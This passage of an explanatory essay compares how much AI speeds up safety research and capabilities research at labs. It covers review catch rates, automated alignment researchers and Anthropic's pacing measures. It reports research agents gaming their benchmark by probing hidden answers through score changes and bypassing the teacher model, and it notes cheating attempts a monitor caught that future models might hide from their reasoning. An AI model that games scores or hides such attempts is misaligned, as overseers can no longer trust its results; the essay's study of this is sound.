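The lab also needs to know the error rate before review. It can estimate the total number of errors by dividing the number reviewers catch in real work by their catch rate. If reviewers catch 9 errors in 400 analyses and their catch rate is 75%, there were probably about 12 errors, and they missed 3. But if natural errors are harder to find than planted ones and the true catch rate is 50%, there were about 18, and they missed 9.

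A mislabelled graph may not matter, but a faulty test of a model's ability to help build weapons could lead to a dangerous release. The lab should calculate the number separately for errors that could change a safety decision, and plant enough of these errors to estimate how many of them reviewers miss.

### When AI makes checking better

Safety staff still need AI, because without it most of the work in a large lab would go unchecked. After Anthropic discovered the gap in its filters, it had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the 133 million stored contractor chats. At one chat a minute, a person would need more than 1,000 working years to read them all. People then read the 62 chats that were flagged as high-risk and were not deliberate tests, and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

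Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents also leave detailed logs, including written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A lab can monitor agents continuously, which its staff wouldn't accept for themselves. If agents take over routine coding, researchers may also have more time to check results, although the lab could use that time for more capabilities research.

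A safety team can also rely on AI too little, because AI finds errors that people miss. Jain and colleagues' checker was much more accurate than the average person, and Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught faults that its engineers had let through.

The best way to divide work between a model and people probably depends on where each makes mistakes. The model can search everything, while people concentrate on the cases where its confidence is low and a random sample of those where it is high. The random sample is essential because the model can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and reviewing only the low-confidence cases would never reveal those errors.

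To find out whether AI has improved checking on balance, a lab should choose a fixed set of important analyses that it would do with or without AI. It can then plant errors in copies of these analyses and randomly assign the copies to staff with AI and staff without it, giving both groups the same time. AI has improved checking if the group using it misses fewer serious errors, including where the AI's verdict is wrong, and doesn't raise so many false alarms that people stop responding. People who later redo some of the real analyses should also find fewer serious errors than before.

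Using a fixed set of analyses avoids counting extra work as a failure because it contains some errors. If AI reduces the share of errors missed from 20% to 10%, escaped errors in the 100 original analyses fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The 300 extra analyses are a benefit, as long as the lab doesn't remove a safeguard because of a result that nobody has properly checked. But if the share missed rises to 25%, escaped errors in the original analyses rise to 0.75, and the lab needs evidence that the extra analyses find enough real dangers to make up for the increase.

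Showing that the share of errors missed had fallen from 20% to 10% would take about 200 reviews of planted errors in each group. That may be too many for one team in a month, but a lab could spread them over a year or share the exercise with other labs. The lab should also have some staff review without AI at the start and end of the year. If they catch fewer errors at the end, the lab has become more dependent on its models, even if its overall catch rate has improved.

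## Compare the help given to safety and to capabilities research

AI can make a lab more productive but less safe if it speeds up safety research less than capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful. This can happen even if safety staff catch every error in their own work, because they have to learn how to control a dangerous ability before anyone builds a model that has it.

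Suppose that without AI's help, a dangerous ability is six years away and the safety work it requires will take five, so the safety work finishes a year early. Now suppose AI makes safety staff twice as productive and capabilities staff three times as productive. If progress rises in proportion, the ability arrives in 2 years but the safety work takes 2.5, so it finishes six months late. An evaluator who looked only at average uplift would still report a large benefit.

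The margin would shrink even if both groups gained equally. If both became 3 times as productive, the safety work would finish four months early instead of a year early. That leaves less time to check the work, which could widen the oversight gap. Chan and colleagues also point out that institutions may not speed up along with AI research. A government that needs a year to write new rules would have had just enough time before the speedup, but four months would be too short.

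The lab could fix the six-month delay by moving researchers from capabilities to safety. If it has 400 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, moving 20 would let the safety work finish just in time and would reduce capabilities output by 5%. This assumes that the 20 are as good at safety research as the people already doing it, and that no other lab builds the dangerous ability sooner.

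The answer can also depend on how much each field relies on computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, with computing held constant, an uplift of 3 makes capabilities research 1.83 times as fast. If the same formula applied to safety research, an uplift of 2 would make that research 1.46 times as fast, and it would finish about seven weeks late. But if safety research depended less on computing, with an exponent of 0.8 on labour, the same uplift would make it 1.74 times as fast, and it would finish about five months early. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much extra labour speeds up each field, as well as how much AI helps its staff.

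### Agents that do safety research

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, is the best-known test of whether AI can do safety research by itself. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

The weak model acts as a teacher and labels training examples, making some mistakes. The strong model learns from those labels. Researchers then calculate how much of the performance gap the strong model has recovered:

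gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat replies and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. The agents recovered 97% of the gap for about $18,000.

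At $150 an hour, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost about $16,800, so the agents produced a much better result for a similar price. But the comparison favoured the agents, because they could invent new methods while the people tuned old ones, and they could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these unlimited submissions let the agents tune their methods against the test set.

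The agents' best method carried over to other small tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was still double the human result. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse.

It is less clear that any of this helps with the models a lab sells. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used a different one, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test. The best method may therefore never have been tried at full scale. The researchers also suspect that their way of extracting the large model's own judgements was too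 crude.

People made several of the important decisions. They chose the problem, built the datasets, defined the score and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

People also had to catch the agents cheating. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose that answer, ignoring the teacher. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

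### A follow-up on real safety failures

In a later study, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and privacy violations. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, depending on the failure. They also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

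Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%, however. Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

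Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable production model, from before most of its safety training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This partly resolves the doubt left by the April experiment, because here the agents' work did help a large model.

But a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a safe model. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts. Anthropic thinks it caught most such attempts, partly because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

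### Whether safety is harder to speed up

Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. A lab can tell whether new training code runs faster, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has stopped deceiving people or has become better at hiding its deception.

OpenAI makes the opposing case that an "automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." If agents can form hypotheses and run experiments, a lab can use them for either safety or capabilities research. But OpenAI also writes that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace.

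The April experiment supports OpenAI's claim that agents can do safety research. It doesn't show that safety research will speed up as much as capabilities research, because Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective score. Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and says that safety research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" questions.

The disagreement is largely about how much of each field's work agents can score. Suppose agents make scoreable work ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. If 60% of capabilities work and 30% of safety work is scoreable, capabilities research becomes 2.2 times as fast and safety research only 1.4 times as fast, even though agents are equally good at scoreable work in both fields. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones.

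Safety research could catch up in two ways. First, agents could take over the well-defined problems, leaving people free to work on the vague ones. Wen and colleagues give this as a main reason for building their agents, and report that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with solutions would have. Second, researchers could find ways to score more of the work. For example, a better way for weak models to supervise strong ones might help to train agents that can judge fuzzier research.

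Both routes depend on people or models designing good tests, and Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck. METR's experience with model-designed tests is discouraging, because its staff found none of them useful. On present evidence, safety research probably gains less than capabilities research overall, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### How to measure the difference

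The easiest method is to ask every team the same survey questions on the same day and compare the answers. Even if everyone overstates their gain, the ratio between the groups will be right as long as they all overstate it by the same proportion. For example, if safety staff answer 4 and capabilities staff answer 6, but the true gains are 2 and 3, the ratio is 1.5 either way. The ratio will be wrong if one group is more sceptical of AI than the other, as safety staff may well be.

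Such a survey can be small. If individual answers typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, about 47 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2 and 3. Anthropic's March 2026 poll had 130 respondents, so the company may already have enough answers for a rough comparison.

A lab can also split its research tests by field, but it has to choose the tasks carefully. Evaluators tend to pick tasks they can score, and a test made up only of scoreable safety tasks would hide the problem Chan and colleagues describe. The test should include scoreable and hard-to-score tasks from both fields, with people grading the hard-to-score ones. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of scoreable tasks and 30% of the others in both fields. If 80% of capabilities tasks are scoreable but only 20% of safety tasks are, the overall success rates will be 70% for capabilities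 and 40% for safety. The lab would then know to work on making safety research easier to score.

Records of computing, agent hours and headcount by team show the resources the lab gives each field. They don't show the results, but they can help explain a difference in uplift. If safety staff gain less from AI but also run far fewer agents, the cause may be a smaller budget or worse tools rather than harder problems.

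### Six percent of research computing

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed measurements for tracking AI development, including computing use. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The research and development total presumably excludes the chips that serve customers.

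This doesn't mean that 6% of Anthropic's research effort went to safety. Some safety research needs few chips, and the April experiment used models small enough to train in under two hours. Suppose safety staff make up 20% of a lab's researchers and use 6% of its research computing. Each then has about a quarter as much computing as a capabilities researcher. That could be enough, or it could be holding them back. To find out, the lab would have to ask them what they would do with more.

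The 6% figure also depends on what counts as safety work. Better methods for supervising strong models could make those models both safer and more useful, so a lab could reasonably put the same experiment in either category. The figure covers only about a week, and it remains Anthropic's own estimate because the company dropped METR's planned check of the division between the two categories.

A series of such figures would be more useful than one. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if labs agree to slow down together, and it has changed its staffing since July. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running its most advanced models to alignment and related projects. If safety's share of computing stayed at 6% after the move, each safety researcher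 would have a smaller share of the total.

### Slowing the use of new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The wording leaves safety researchers free to use the new model at once, which gives them a short head start.

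The head start is small because capabilities researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 90 days, and its capabilities researchers have an uplift of 3 with the new model and 2.5 with the previous one. A 14-day wait lowers their average uplift from 3 to 2.92, and a 60-day wait lowers it to 2.67.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that someone could steal and run) and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

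Forecasters expect a much smaller effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Estimated delay, according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
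|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Median of 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues, and a run that starts in January can presumably use what researchers discover in the meantime. The two sets of estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so they aren't independent. Lifland also describes the uncertainty as high.

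Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and it clearly does little to delay dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic hopes to gain more than delay. If six weeks of extra work prevents someone from stealing the next model, the wait could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Moving 100 people to safety work may also matter more than either delay, because it changes the relative speed of safety and capabilities research for as long as they stay there.

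### Whether a faster lab benefits the public

OpenAI argues that automated research can benefit the public by making advanced AI cheaper, helping to solve alignment and building defences against dangerous AI. But it says these benefits don't make rapid self-improvement a goal worth pursuing in itself, and that the decision whether to pursue it should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

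Amodei also expects enormous benefits from AI, including cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that investing in safety is no longer enough and that capabilities must advance more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up." In the worked example, this means accepting a capabilities uplift below 3 as well as trying to raise the safety uplift above 2. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly for fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

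In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

Lifland goes further and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal for a modest slowdown, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

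Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI accelerating the research. He thinks this is longer than America's lead over China and therefore requires an international agreement. Anthropic's experiments don't settle the disagreement, because they show agents making fast progress on problems that people already know how to score. Speeding up a lab could also make it safer if most of the remaining safety problems are like that. But if the hardest part is finding out what to score, the same agents could bring dangerous models closer while barely speeding up that part.
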